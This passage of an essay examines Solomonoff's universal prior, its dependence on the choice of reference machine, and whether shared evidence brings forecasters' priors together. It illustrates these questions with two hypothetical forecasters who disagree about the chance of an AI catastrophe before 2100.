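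A universal machine also has programs that print a few digits and then run forever without printing more. Suppose program 11 printed 00 and then nothing else. The outputs of all three programs would begin with 00, so M(00) would be 1, but M(000) would be 3/4 and M(001) would be 0. After seeing 00, a forecaster who used these figures directly would give 75% to a 0 and 0% to a 1. Her credences would add up to only 75%, so a bookmaker could exploit her as he exploited Carl, whose credences added up to 90%. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) fixes this by dividing each of the two figures by their sum, which raises her 75% to 100%.

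### The same prior as an average over hypotheses

The universal prior also covers things that seem partly random, such as the weather, even though each program on the toy machine prints a fixed sequence. On a universal machine, the first part of a program can specify another machine to simulate, and the rest is that machine's input. If the simulated machine copies its input to its output, random input produces random output, which amounts to the hypothesis that the data come from a fair coin. Other machines turn fair tosses into the tosses of a biased coin, or into a sequence of wet and dry days in which rain tends to follow rain.

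Now group together all the programs that begin by naming the same machine. Their combined weight for the data x is the weight of the name multiplied by the probability that the named machine prints x when its input is random. Adding up the groups gives

M(x) = sum of w(h) × P(x given h), over all hypotheses h that a machine can represent

This is an ordinary Bayesian average, with w(h) as the prior on each hypothesis. Hutter sets w(h) to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities h gives. Sterkenburg cites a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that every universal machine yields an average of this kind for some computable set of weights, and that every computable set of weights corresponds to some universal machine.

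The average has a property called dominance. None of its terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(h) × P(x given h)

Suppose a hypothesis has a 20-bit program, and so a weight of about one in a million. M then assigns any sequence of outcomes at least about a millionth of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. Under the logarithmic score, the total penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole sequence of outcomes, so M's total can never exceed the hypothesis's by more than 20 bits. This limit holds however many predictions are made, even if the hypothesis is false.

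### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Suppose next that one of the hypotheses is true, so that the data really do arise with the probabilities it gives. Anyone who reports different probabilities will, on average, pay a higher logarithmic penalty than someone who reports the true ones. For a single bit, the average extra penalty is at least about 2.9 times the square of the difference between the reported probability and the true one. But dominance limits M's total extra penalty to K(h) bits, so the squared differences must have a limited total as well. Solomonoff proved this in 1978. In Hutter's statement of the theorem,

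expected total squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(true source) + a constant

The error is the difference between M's probability that the next bit is 0 and the true probability, and the total covers infinitely many predictions. Half of ln 2 is about 0.35, so if the true source has a 100-bit program, the total squared error is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. On average, M can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 predictions, however long the sequence is. As the sequence gets longer, M's predictions almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. This holds for every source that satisfies the theorem's assumption, and M does not need to be given the true source in advance.

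The assumption is that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as we like. A computable source can still be random, like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even though no program can predict the next toss. But the assumption excludes any process whose probabilities no program could calculate, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to judge whether nature contains such processes. He recalls the statistician Mark Schervish joking that, as far as he knew, nature was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

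The theorem also leaves open where in the sequence the errors will fall. Solomonoff considered a system that has become very accurate after answering many questions about algebra, and then starts getting questions about linguistics. He accepted that it would make large errors again, but pointed out that a source that can answer questions in both subjects needs a much longer program, so the limit on the total error is higher too. The theorem therefore still holds, but it gives little assurance about the first answer on linguistics. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has much the same problem, because she is predicting something that has not happened before. A limit on total error over an endless sequence is compatible with a large error on that one prediction.

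### Why nobody can compute the universal prior

To work out M(x), we would need to know every program whose output starts with x. We can run a program and watch what it prints. But if it has printed half of x and is still running, it may print the rest later or never, and no general method can determine which.

The reason goes back to Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose someone had written a checker that could always tell whether a program would eventually stop. She could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. A method for telling whether a program will ever print the rest of x would also solve the halting problem, so it is impossible too.

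We can still approximate M(x) from below. We run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. When a program first prints x, we add its weight to a running total. The total never falls, and in time it gets as close to M(x) as we like. But we never know how close it is, because any program that is still running might add to it later.

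Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose that after a week of searching we have found programs with a total weight of 0.02 that continue x with a 0, and programs with a total weight of 0.01 that continue it with a 1. Our estimate for a 0 is then 2/3. If the next day's search finds more programs, with a total weight of 0.03, that continue x with a 1, the estimate falls to 1/3. The estimate will eventually settle on the right value, but it can move in either direction before then, and we can't tell when it has settled. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions, unlike M(x), cannot be approximated from below.

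An argument that Putnam made against Carnap shows that any method that learns every computable pattern must be uncomputable. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the method gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. A program can produce this sequence by running the method and choosing each bit this way. Yet the method never gives more than 50% to the bit that comes next, so it never learns the pattern.

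Solomonoff accepted this and recommended searching for the set of programs with the largest total weight that one can find in the time available. He described the universal prior as a gold standard for judging practical methods. By Putnam's argument, however, any approximation a computer can run will fail to learn some computable patterns.

### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Scientists routinely follow it, but it is hard to say why simpler theories should be more likely to be true. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior follows both Occam's advice and that of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who said to keep every theory that fits. The prior sums over every program that reproduces the data and gives shorter ones more weight. They even write that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem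 of formalising the best possible inductive inference is solved.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rejects some writers' suggestion that the convergence theorem also provides the missing justification for the razor. As he sets it out, their argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour data with short descriptions and converge on the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

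Sterkenburg replies that these predictors converge because they are Bayesian averages, not because they prefer simplicity. Each one averages over the hypotheses that a machine can represent, and any Bayesian average will converge on the true hypothesis if it gave that hypothesis some initial weight, however small and for whatever reason. The only assumption the predictors need is that the source is computable. The argument then shows only that people who assume a computable source will predict well if the source is computable, which gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones.

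Suppose we swap two of the toy machine's weights, so that four zeros followed by ones gets 1/2 and an endless run of zeros gets 1/4. After 0000, the probability of another 0 is now 1/3 instead of 2/3. But once the fifth digit has appeared, a forecaster with the swapped weights and one with the original weights will both be right about every later digit, because neither gave the true sequence a weight of zero. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg identifies dominance as the property that provably makes the universal prior reliable, and he finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also points out that feeding the machine tosses of a biased coin would give the same family of priors. A program's weight would then depend on which bits it contains as well as on how many.

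The weights a predictor gives to hypotheses affect how quickly it learns. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−20), the total extra penalty is at most 20 bits, while with a weight of 2^(−1000) it could be as much as 1,000 bits. A defender of the razor could cite this as a reason to favour simple hypotheses, but any set of weights leads to fast learning if it gives the true hypothesis a high weight, even when that hypothesis is complicated. To show that favouring simple hypotheses will usually work better, the defender would have to show that the world tends to be simple, which is what the razor was supposed to establish.

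A weaker defence is that some bias against length is unavoidable. Infinitely many hypotheses have to share a total weight of 1, so only a limited number can have a weight above any given level, and all but a few of the very long programs must get very little. But this does not determine which hypotheses get the most weight, and the difference between 2/3 and 1/3 after 0000 came entirely from that. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which summarises Sterkenburg's objection, treats the philosophical question as still open. Sterkenburg seems to be right on the narrower question of what the convergence theorem establishes. The theorem shows that the universal prior will do well in the long run, but it would show the same for a prior with quite different weights, and a one-off forecast depends on the weights.

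### What a forecast of AI catastrophe would be

Let x be a record of everything anyone has observed so far, written out in bits. Some of the programs that reproduce x go on to print a future that contains an AI catastrophe before 2100, on whatever definition the forecasters have agreed, and others go on to print a future without one. The forecast is the share of the weight that belongs to the programs with a catastrophe:

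P(catastrophe given x) = weight of programs that print x and then a catastrophe / weight of all programs that print x and continue to 2100

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single program accounts for nearly all the weight on each side. The log-odds of catastrophe, in bits, are then the difference in length between the two programs. Ada's 20% would be correct if the program with the catastrophe were 2 bits longer than the one without it, and Ben's 1% would be correct if it were 6.6 bits longer. A program that reproduced all of human observation would presumably be enormous, but Ada and Ben disagree by only 4.6 bits, which is less than the 8 bits that a single character takes up in an ordinary text file.

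Extinction would leave no one to continue the record, but it is safer to imagine that the record continues without us and shows that no people are left. Some writers instead interpret the weight of the programs that print x and then nothing more as something like the probability that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if bits can represent any event, they can represent this one too. Solomonoff's correction also divides out the weight of these programs, so if they stood for extinction, the corrected forecast would leave extinction out.

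If Ada and Ben used the same record, definition and reference machine, there would be exactly one correct forecast, so at least one of them would be wrong. Neither could find out who was wrong, because nobody can compute the two weights. If they used different reference machines, a difference of a few bits in program length could account for the entire gap between 20% and 1%.

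## Whether the universal prior is free of the observer: the choice of reference machine

If Ada and Ben can each choose a reference machine, they may end up with different "universal" priors, so choosing a machine is another way of choosing a prior. The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose Ada measures program lengths on machine A and Ben measures them on machine B. Because A is universal, there is a string of bits that Ada can put in front of any program for B to make A print what B would have printed. This string acts as an interpreter for B's language, and the length of the shortest such string is the translation constant from B to A, c.

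Now take any data x and the shortest program that prints x on B. With the interpreter in front, it prints x on A as well, and its length is c plus the complexity of x on B. The shortest program for x on A may be shorter than this, but it cannot be longer, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives a limit in the other direction, with its own constant. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger constant, whatever x is. This is the invariance theorem. A similar limit holds for the universal prior, because every program for B reappears on A with c extra bits:

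M_A(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_B(x)

The two constants can differ greatly. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses. He defines a second machine, U_bad, that prints s if its input is 0 and runs the rest of the input on U_nice if its input starts with 1. Any program for U_nice runs on U_bad with one extra bit, so U_bad is universal too. But U_nice can simulate U_bad only with an interpreter that contains s, which takes about a million bits. The probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than 1/2 on U_bad.

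A forecast compares the weights of two possible futures, so both constants, *a* and *b*, affect it. When Ben moves from his machine to Ada's, the weight of one future can fall by up to *a* bits while the weight of the other rises by up to *b* bits. The log-odds between them can therefore change by up to *a* + *b* bits.

### Swapping two codes

A small change to the toy machine with three programs is enough to change a prediction. Here are its original codes, and the codes of a second machine that swaps the first two.

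| Output | Original code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000… (zeros for ever) | 0 | 10 |
| 0000111111… (four zeros, then ones) | 10 | 0 |
| 0101010101… (alternating) | 11 | 11 |

The new codes give the programs the swapped weights from the discussion of Occam's razor, so the probability of another zero after 0000 falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Each code's length has changed by at most one bit, but the log-odds of a zero have fallen by two bits, from +1 to −1, which is the largest change that constants of one bit each allow.

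The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why it is hard to defend the view that zeros for ever is the simpler pattern and the second machine is perverse. He used an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the record supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". We might call green simpler because the definition of grue mentions observation. But people who grew up with the word "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, otherwise green) would have to define a green emerald as one that is grue if observed and bleen if not, and to them green would be the complicated colour.

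Neth applies this to reference machines. On what he calls a natural machine, endless zeros have a shorter program than zeros followed by ones, while on a "gruesome" machine they have a longer one. Which program is shorter depends on which operations the programming language treats as basic. Python favours endless zeros, but people designed it to make the things they usually want easy to write. Neth concludes that unless someone can give a principled reason to prefer natural machines, the universal prior provides no reason to expect another zero.

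Forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about hypotheses with much the same structure. "The world goes on as before" and "the world goes on as before until AI systems surpass people, and then does not" fit past observations equally well. Which of the two has the extra clause depends on the language used to state them.

### How much disagreement the constant could explain

Ada's 20% and Ben's 1% are 4.6 bits apart in log-odds. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, at 20% and 0.12%, are 7.7 bits apart. Both gaps are smaller than the eight bits in one character of text, and an interpreter for a real programming language usually runs to thousands of characters. Even if each machine could emulate the other with an interpreter of only 100 characters, the invariance theorem would allow their log-odds to differ by up to 1,600 bits. So the theorem doesn't rule out that the choice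 of machine accounts for all of either gap.

But the theorem only sets a maximum on the difference between two machines. It does not show that they assign different odds in any particular case. U_nice and U_bad have a translation constant of about a million bits in one direction, yet for any string other than s, the programs on U_bad are the programs on U_nice with a 1 in front. This halves all their weights and leaves the odds between them unchanged. If Ada used U_nice and Ben used U_bad, they would agree about AI catastrophe unless the question involved s. To attribute Ada and Ben's disagreement to their machines, one would have to show that switching machines lengthens the program for one future more than the program for the other. Since nobody can compute these lengths, this explanation of a real disagreement is possible but untested.

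It is easy, though, to build machines whose priors differ. Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring only if we pick the two machines first and then look at longer and longer strings, because the constant then becomes negligible relative to the length of the string. If we pick the string first, we can choose machines that make the ratio between the probabilities their priors give it as large or small as we like.

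A forecaster is in the second situation, because the record of human observation already exists. Suppose someone builds a machine that prints the whole record followed by a safe century when its input is 00, and the whole record followed by a catastrophe when its input is 0100. If the input starts with 1, the machine runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine, so the new machine is universal too. The two special programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Every ordinary program for the record is so long that it adds practically nothing, so the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 4, which is Ada's 20%. If the code for catastrophe is 010000000 instead of 0100, the odds are 1 to 128, or about 0.8%, close to Ben's forecast.

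Both machines are obviously rigged, and only someone who had already seen some data could have built them. But everyone chooses a machine after seeing some data, and the definition of a universal machine allows both of these.

### Looking for the right machine

Most people would agree that U_bad is contrived, but it is hard to turn this judgement into a rule that doesn't itself depend on the choice of machine.

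Müller's idea was that contrived machines are hard to imitate. He imagined feeding a universal machine one random bit. The machine's behavior on the rest of its input then defines another machine, and at least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is also universal. A random walk moves to that machine, choosing by coin toss if both are universal, and then repeats the process. The walk goes from U_bad to U_nice in a single step, but it can get from U_nice to U_bad only through a run of about a million particular bits. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for averaging all the universal priors, and the result would not depend on any one machine.

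Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. His proof constructs an infinite series of universal machines. The walk reads one bit at the first machine, two at the second, three at the third, and so on. If all the bits it reads at a machine are zeros, it leaves the series. Otherwise it goes on to the next machine. Its chances of leaving are 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and they shrink so fast that it has about a 29% chance of never leaving. As a result, the share of time that the walk spends at any given machine tends to zero. Müller likens the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly leads to a slightly modified copy of itself.

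The walk settles down if we confine it to certain smaller sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller showed that this choice is arbitrary too. If we rename everything the machines in a working set print, using any reversible rule that a computer can follow, we get another set that works just as well, with the probabilities moved to the new names. In his example, a physicist who writes down the state of a box of gas as a string of bits can list the positions of the particles before or after their velocities, and can choose among many data formats. Müller believes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this freedom to rename.

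He argues that his general conclusion holds for all possible attempts, but his theorems cover only his own approach. Imitation between machines works the same way before and after the renaming, so it can't be used to determine which names are natural. A successful attempt would therefore need some other reason to prefer one set of names, such as one based on physics or the purpose of the forecast.

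A more modest rule would accept only machines that have short compilers to and from an agreed reference machine. (A compiler here does the job of the interpreter in the invariance theorem.) This would exclude U_bad and the machines rigged for Ada and Ben, because their compilers would have to contain s or the entire record. But it requires people to agree on a machine first. They can't identify one by looking for a group of machines with short compilers to each other, such as Python and C, because the renamed versions of those machines, which can be gruesome, have compilers to each other of exactly the same length.

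Short compilers also allow large differences between forecasts of AI risk. An instruction to swap two codes can be brief, yet such a swap was enough to turn 2/3 into 1/3. To guarantee that the choice of machines could not put Ada and Ben 4.6 bits apart, the two compilers would need a combined length of less than 4.6 bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, and try to make the choice of machine matter less. A forecaster can put all her background knowledge, at the extreme the whole of science, before the data, or give it to the machine as extra input when she measures the complexity of each hypothesis. They argue that with this much background knowledge, the choice of machine will mostly not affect the predictions.

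They show the value of such knowledge with a sequence that repeats one complicated image, whose complexity is about a million bits. Before the first image, the theoretical limit on the predictor's errors is about a million. After it, the limit on future errors is very small, because the rest of the sequence only repeats that image. But they say that past data help little if the future will be vastly different, and forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about whether it will be.

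The formula for AI catastrophe already follows their proposal, since x contains everything anyone has observed. The predictions of any two fixed machines tend to converge as data accumulate, but even after a long record they may not have converged on this question. Two programs could output the same million digits and then differ on the next one, as with 0000 on the toy machine.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes the universe itself as an objective reference machine. He defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. The prior probability of a device then falls exponentially with its volume V, as e^(−λV), where λ is a number that someone has to choose.

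Özkural favours measuring volume in Planck units, the natural units of physics. He calls λ = 1 the unbiased choice but says that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. The choice of unit makes an enormous difference. Suppose the smallest device for one future is a cubic nanometre larger than the smallest device for another. The extra volume lowers the first future's log-odds by 1.4 bits if λ is 1 per cubic nanometre, but by more than 10^77 bits if λ is 1 per Planck volume, because a cubic nanometre contains more than 10^77 Planck volumes. Özkural also proposes six other measures of complexity, based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), each with its own version of the prior.

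According to Özkural, Solomonoff once found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he considered a necessary part of the method. Özkural agrees that hard problems require such information and supplies it by giving the machine a memory bank. If Ada and Ben fill their memory banks differently, they can still reach different forecasts.

Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a good argument for a most natural machine, but he suspects it would really be an argument for particular assumptions about how the world behaves. He seems right about the attempts so far. Rules that use only the mathematics of machines fail to single one out, and rules that add something else need a further choice that the mathematics does not justify. He also points out that any forecasting method a computer can carry out counts as an approximation to the universal prior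 on some machine. Ada and Ben could both truthfully describe their methods this way, so the description would give neither an advantage.

### When a bad machine does permanent damage

A bad choice of machine does limited harm to a forecaster who only watches and predicts. If the data follow a computable pattern, changing the machine raises the limit on her total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that acts on its predictions has no such guarantee. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which starts from a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

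Leike and Hutter prove that some universal priors give most of their weight to an environment in which departing from a particular policy brings zero reward for ever. They call such a prior dogmatic, and they can construct one for any computable policy. If the policy is to stay in a room, for example, AIXI gets zero reward for ever once it leaves. As long as it stays inside, the environment gives it exactly the observations and rewards that an ordinary universal prior would lead it to expect.

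Suppose the trap gets 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary prior gets 1/11, with rewards between 0 and 1. Even if leaving earned the maximum reward under the ordinary prior, it would be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will therefore stay inside as long as it expects more than 0.1 from staying. Its observations inside cannot change these weights, because the trap and the ordinary prior predict the same ones. If the trap does not exist, AIXI could discover this by leaving once, but it never leaves.

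Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, every action looks equally good to the agent, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. They admit that the reference machine defining this prior is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, but they cannot exclude it without an accepted definition of a natural machine.

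Making the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend can help. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best policy. This agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. To limit how much reward the agent loses along the way, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Human extinction violates that assumption. A government that is nearly certain some kind of AI system would be fatal, and so never permits one, will not find out if it is wrong, but testing its belief would be fatal if it is right.

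### Whose observations, and in what code

Suppose Ada and Ben agree on a reference machine. The universal prior predicts how a particular record will continue, and their records will differ unless they pool what they know. Even then, they have to agree on how to encode the pooled record in bits.

The code can matter as much as the machine. Ada and Ben both use the original toy machine. Ada writes 0 for each day without an accident and 1 for each day with one. Ben does the same for four days, then swaps the two symbols from the fifth day on. After four days without an accident, both have written 0000, and the machine gives a probability of 2/3 to another 0. That is a 2/3 chance of a day without an accident for Ada, but a 2/3 chance of an accident for Ben. Although they have the same machine and have seen the same events, their odds of an accident differ by a factor of four, or two bits.

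Ben's code is as strange as grue, and we would like to rule it out for the same reason. But ordinary codes also differ, as in Neth's stock market example. Neth sets this problem aside because he regards the dependence on the machine as the more direct worry.

The observer has a much larger role in *Law without law* (Müller, 2019), a proposal about the foundations of physics. Müller starts from the question "What will I see next?" and represents everything in an observer's memory and current observations as a string of bits. He postulates that a form of the universal prior, applied to this string alone, determines the chances of what the observer sees next. He derives, without assuming an external world, that it will look to observers as if they lived in one with simple, probabilistic laws. The individual bits have no meaning of their own, and he compares the choice of code to the mostly arbitrary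 choice of coordinates in general relativity.

Müller intends his probabilities to be objective chances, and an observer need not believe them or even be able to hold beliefs. But they still depend on the observer's state. His theory is speculative, and forecasters can use the universal prior without accepting it. They must still decide whose record to use and which continuations count as a catastrophe in order to turn a prediction about someone's observations into one about humanity.

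Ada and Ben could agree on all of this, and the universal prior would then give them both the same forecast. Two other forecasters could agree on a different machine and be committed to a different number, and neither pair would have broken any rule of Solomonoff's theory.

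## Whether shared evidence brings different priors together

Forecasters who start from different priors might still agree if they see enough of the same evidence. Subjectivists cite this possibility to answer the objection that their view makes science a matter of taste, and defenders of the universal prior cite it to argue that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Theorems support both arguments, but only under conditions that forecasters may not meet.

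### Agreed likelihood ratios leave the gap in bits unchanged

If Ada and Ben agree about the likelihood ratios, as they did about the warning sign, shared evidence never narrows the gap of 4.6 bits between them. Their percentages can still come close, but only near 0 or 100%. Evidence of 20 to 1 for catastrophe puts Ada at 83% and Ben at 17%, which is as far apart as their percentages can get. They come within one percentage point of each other only when the evidence for catastrophe reaches about 9,400 to 1, or 13.2 bits, which puts Ada at 99.96% and Ben at 98.96%. Evidence of 24 to 1 against catastrophe is enough to bring them that close, because both started low. It takes Ada down to 1.03% and Ben to 0.04%.

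### Evidence that drives people apart

Ada and Ben may also update in opposite directions on the same finding. Suppose Ben thinks that warning signs usually lead engineers to repair the fault, so he expects to see one twice as often in safe futures as in catastrophic ones. His likelihood ratio is 1/2, while Ada's is still 8. A warning sign then lowers his credence from 1% to 0.5% and raises hers to 67%, and the gap between them grows from 4.6 bits to 8.6.

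Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that evidence moves two people further apart on a claim, in opposite directions, exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other. In their example, two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. They then learn who won the two nominations. The first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate, while the second thinks it picked its stronger one, so their forecasts move to 33% and 67% without either of them making a mistake.

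*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) takes earlier research to suggest that Bayesians move apart like this only if they are also uncertain about another question. The pollsters are uncertain which candidate is stronger, and Ada and Ben are uncertain whether engineers act on warnings. More evidence could settle those questions too. If Ada and Ben could keep observing forever, would they have to agree eventually?

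### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with different priors should expect shared evidence to bring their opinions together, under one main condition, called absolute continuity. Ada's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's if Ben gives some probability, however small, to every event to which Ada gives some.

Suppose Ada's prior meets this condition, and she and Ben see the same growing record, which will eventually settle every question they are asking. By the theorem, Ada must then give probability 1 to their opinions merging. Merging means that the largest gap between their credences, across all events however far in the future, shrinks towards zero. If Ben's prior is also absolutely continuous with respect to Ada's, he must give merging probability 1 as well.

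The argument, roughly, depends on the ratio between the probabilities that Ada and Ben gave in advance to the record so far. Whenever their predictions differ, the next observation changes this ratio. If Ada's prior is right and their predictions keep differing substantially, Ben's probability for the record shrinks towards zero as a fraction of hers. Ben gives probability zero to the event that this goes on for ever, so by the condition Ada does too.

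The condition does not limit how far apart the two can start. Nielsen and Stewart point out that credences of 99% and 1% are compatible with it, while credences of one in a million and zero are not. A careful person can avoid giving zero to anything she might observe, but that is not enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose Ada is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Ben is certain that it lands heads 50% of the time. Both give some probability to every finite run of heads and tails. Yet Ada is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at 60%, and Ben gives that probability zero. They will go on forecasting 60% and 50% however many tosses they see.

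Nobody can avoid such zeros altogether, because an endless record can unfold in too many ways for a prior to give each one a positive probability. Two people may also assign zero to different possibilities. Nielsen and Stewart therefore deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, which in their view assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. However, *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially a necessary condition for merging.

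### Almost surely, by whose lights?

Mathematicians say that something happens "almost surely" if it has probability 1. In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the probability is Ada's own.

Suppose AI systems have begun to cause an accident every day. Ada and Ben are both certain that the run will end, and that no more accidents will follow the first day without one. Each morning until then, Ada puts the chance of an accident that day at 80% and Ben puts it at 20%. Their priors meet the condition in both directions, because both give some probability to a run of any finite length and none to an endless run. On the first day without an accident, they will agree about everything. But if the accidents never stop, Ada and Ben will disagree by 60 percentage points every morning. This would not contradict the theorem, because both gave an endless run zero probability.

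An event with probability zero can still happen. Any particular endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, but if someone tossed a coin forever, one of those sequences would occur. The theorem therefore shows what Ada and Ben must expect, given their priors, but they could both be wrong.

### Universal priors merge

Suppose Ada and Ben use universal priors based on different reference machines. If her machine can run his programs with an interpreter of *c* bits, her prior gives every event at least 2^(−c) times the probability his does, so it cannot give zero to an event unless his does too. The same holds with the machines exchanged. Each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and Ada and Ben should both be certain that they will merge. (The argument counts the end of the record as one more possible outcome.)

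This holds even for the two machines built to give catastrophe probabilities of 20% and 0.8%. Neth calls it the convergence reply to the worry about reference machines. Solomonoff's convergence theorem strengthens the reply. If the data have a computable source, both forecasters' predictions will almost surely approach the true probabilities.

The "almost surely" matters here too, because Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, constructed an exception for a fair coin. They build a sequence whose nth bit is 0 if a universal prior assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the sequence so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. The sequence passes every test of randomness that a computer could carry out. They then mix the universal prior with a forecaster designed around this sequence, which produces another universal prior. The new prior gives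 the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a steady proportion of steps, forever, although the correct probability is 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter later proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other.

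These exceptions matter little in practice. A fair coin has probability zero of producing Hutter and Muchnik's sequence, and no program can print it. Even on such a sequence, dominance keeps the total logarithmic penalties of any two forecasters with universal priors within a fixed number of bits of each other.

### What a computable prior must rule out

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute a universal prior. Ada and Ben would have to use computable approximations, and Putnam's argument against Carnap shows that any such approximation will fail to learn some computable pattern, however much data it is given.

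The uniform prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so it gives each sequence of n bits a probability of 2^(−n). Putnam's recipe always writes the less probable bit, but under this prior the two bits are equally probable at every step. If the recipe breaks ties by writing 0, it writes zeros forever. This is about as simple as a pattern can be, yet after a million zeros the uniform prior still gives only a 50% probability that the next bit is 0.

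Ada could repair this by moving half her weight to the hypothesis that every digit is 0 and leaving the other half on the fair coin. She now gives 75% to the first digit being 0, so the recipe produces a 1. That rules out the all-zeros hypothesis and leaves only the fair coin, so every later step is a tie and the recipe produces a 0. With this prior, she can never learn the sequence 1000000…. If she repairs that as well, the recipe will produce another sequence that she can't learn with the repaired prior.

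The same thing happens to any prior a computer can calculate. Each bit the recipe produces has probability at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so the first n bits have probability at most 2^(−n). The infinite sequence therefore has probability zero, even though it is computable.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior have one reply to the objection that it depends on the machine, which is that all universal priors merge. They have another to the objection that nobody can compute it, which is that we can use approximations. Neth argues that the two replies do not work together:

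1. To guide anyone's forecasts, an approximation has to be computable. It also has to be coherent, or a bookmaker could exploit whoever used it.
2. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and each may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out.
4. If so, neither is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that they will merge.

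Merging guarantees that the choice of machine will stop mattering only for exact universal priors, which nobody can use. People who use approximations lose that guarantee. Agreeing on a machine would not restore it, because two people could approximate the same universal prior by different methods.

Ada's repaired prior can be applied to accidents, with 0 standing for a day without one and 1 for a day with one. She gives half her weight to no accident ever happening and half to the fair coin. Ben gives half his weight to an accident on the first day and none afterwards, and half to the fair coin. Putnam's recipe produces Ben's favourite sequence from Ada's prior, and Ada's from Ben's. If no accident ever happens, Ada soon becomes almost certain that none will. The first day rules out Ben's favourite sequence and leaves him with only the fair coin, so he puts the chance of an accident on each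 later day at 50%, for ever.

Nielsen and Stewart prove that in such cases, if two people share growing evidence that eventually settles every question, each must be certain that their credences will either merge or polarise. Polarising means that the largest gap between their credences tends to 100 percentage points. The probability each person gives to merging is the share of her prior that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's. For Ada this is the half she put on the fair coin, so she must give 50% to merging with Ben and 50% to polarising. She gives no probability to the largest gap settling at, say, 60 points.

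Polarising in this sense is less dramatic than it sounds, because the largest gap may concern a question about the endless future, such as whether there will ever be an accident, while the two forecasts for the next day are nearly 100% and 50%. Neth's argument also shows only that approximations may fail to merge, and two people who know each other's methods can guard against this with a small change to their priors. Suppose Ben gives a 1% chance to Ada's prior being the right one and keeps 99% on his own. The table shows how confident each would be that there will never be an accident.

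| Days so far, all without an accident | Ada | Ben | Ben, with 1% on Ada's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 0% | 99.99% |

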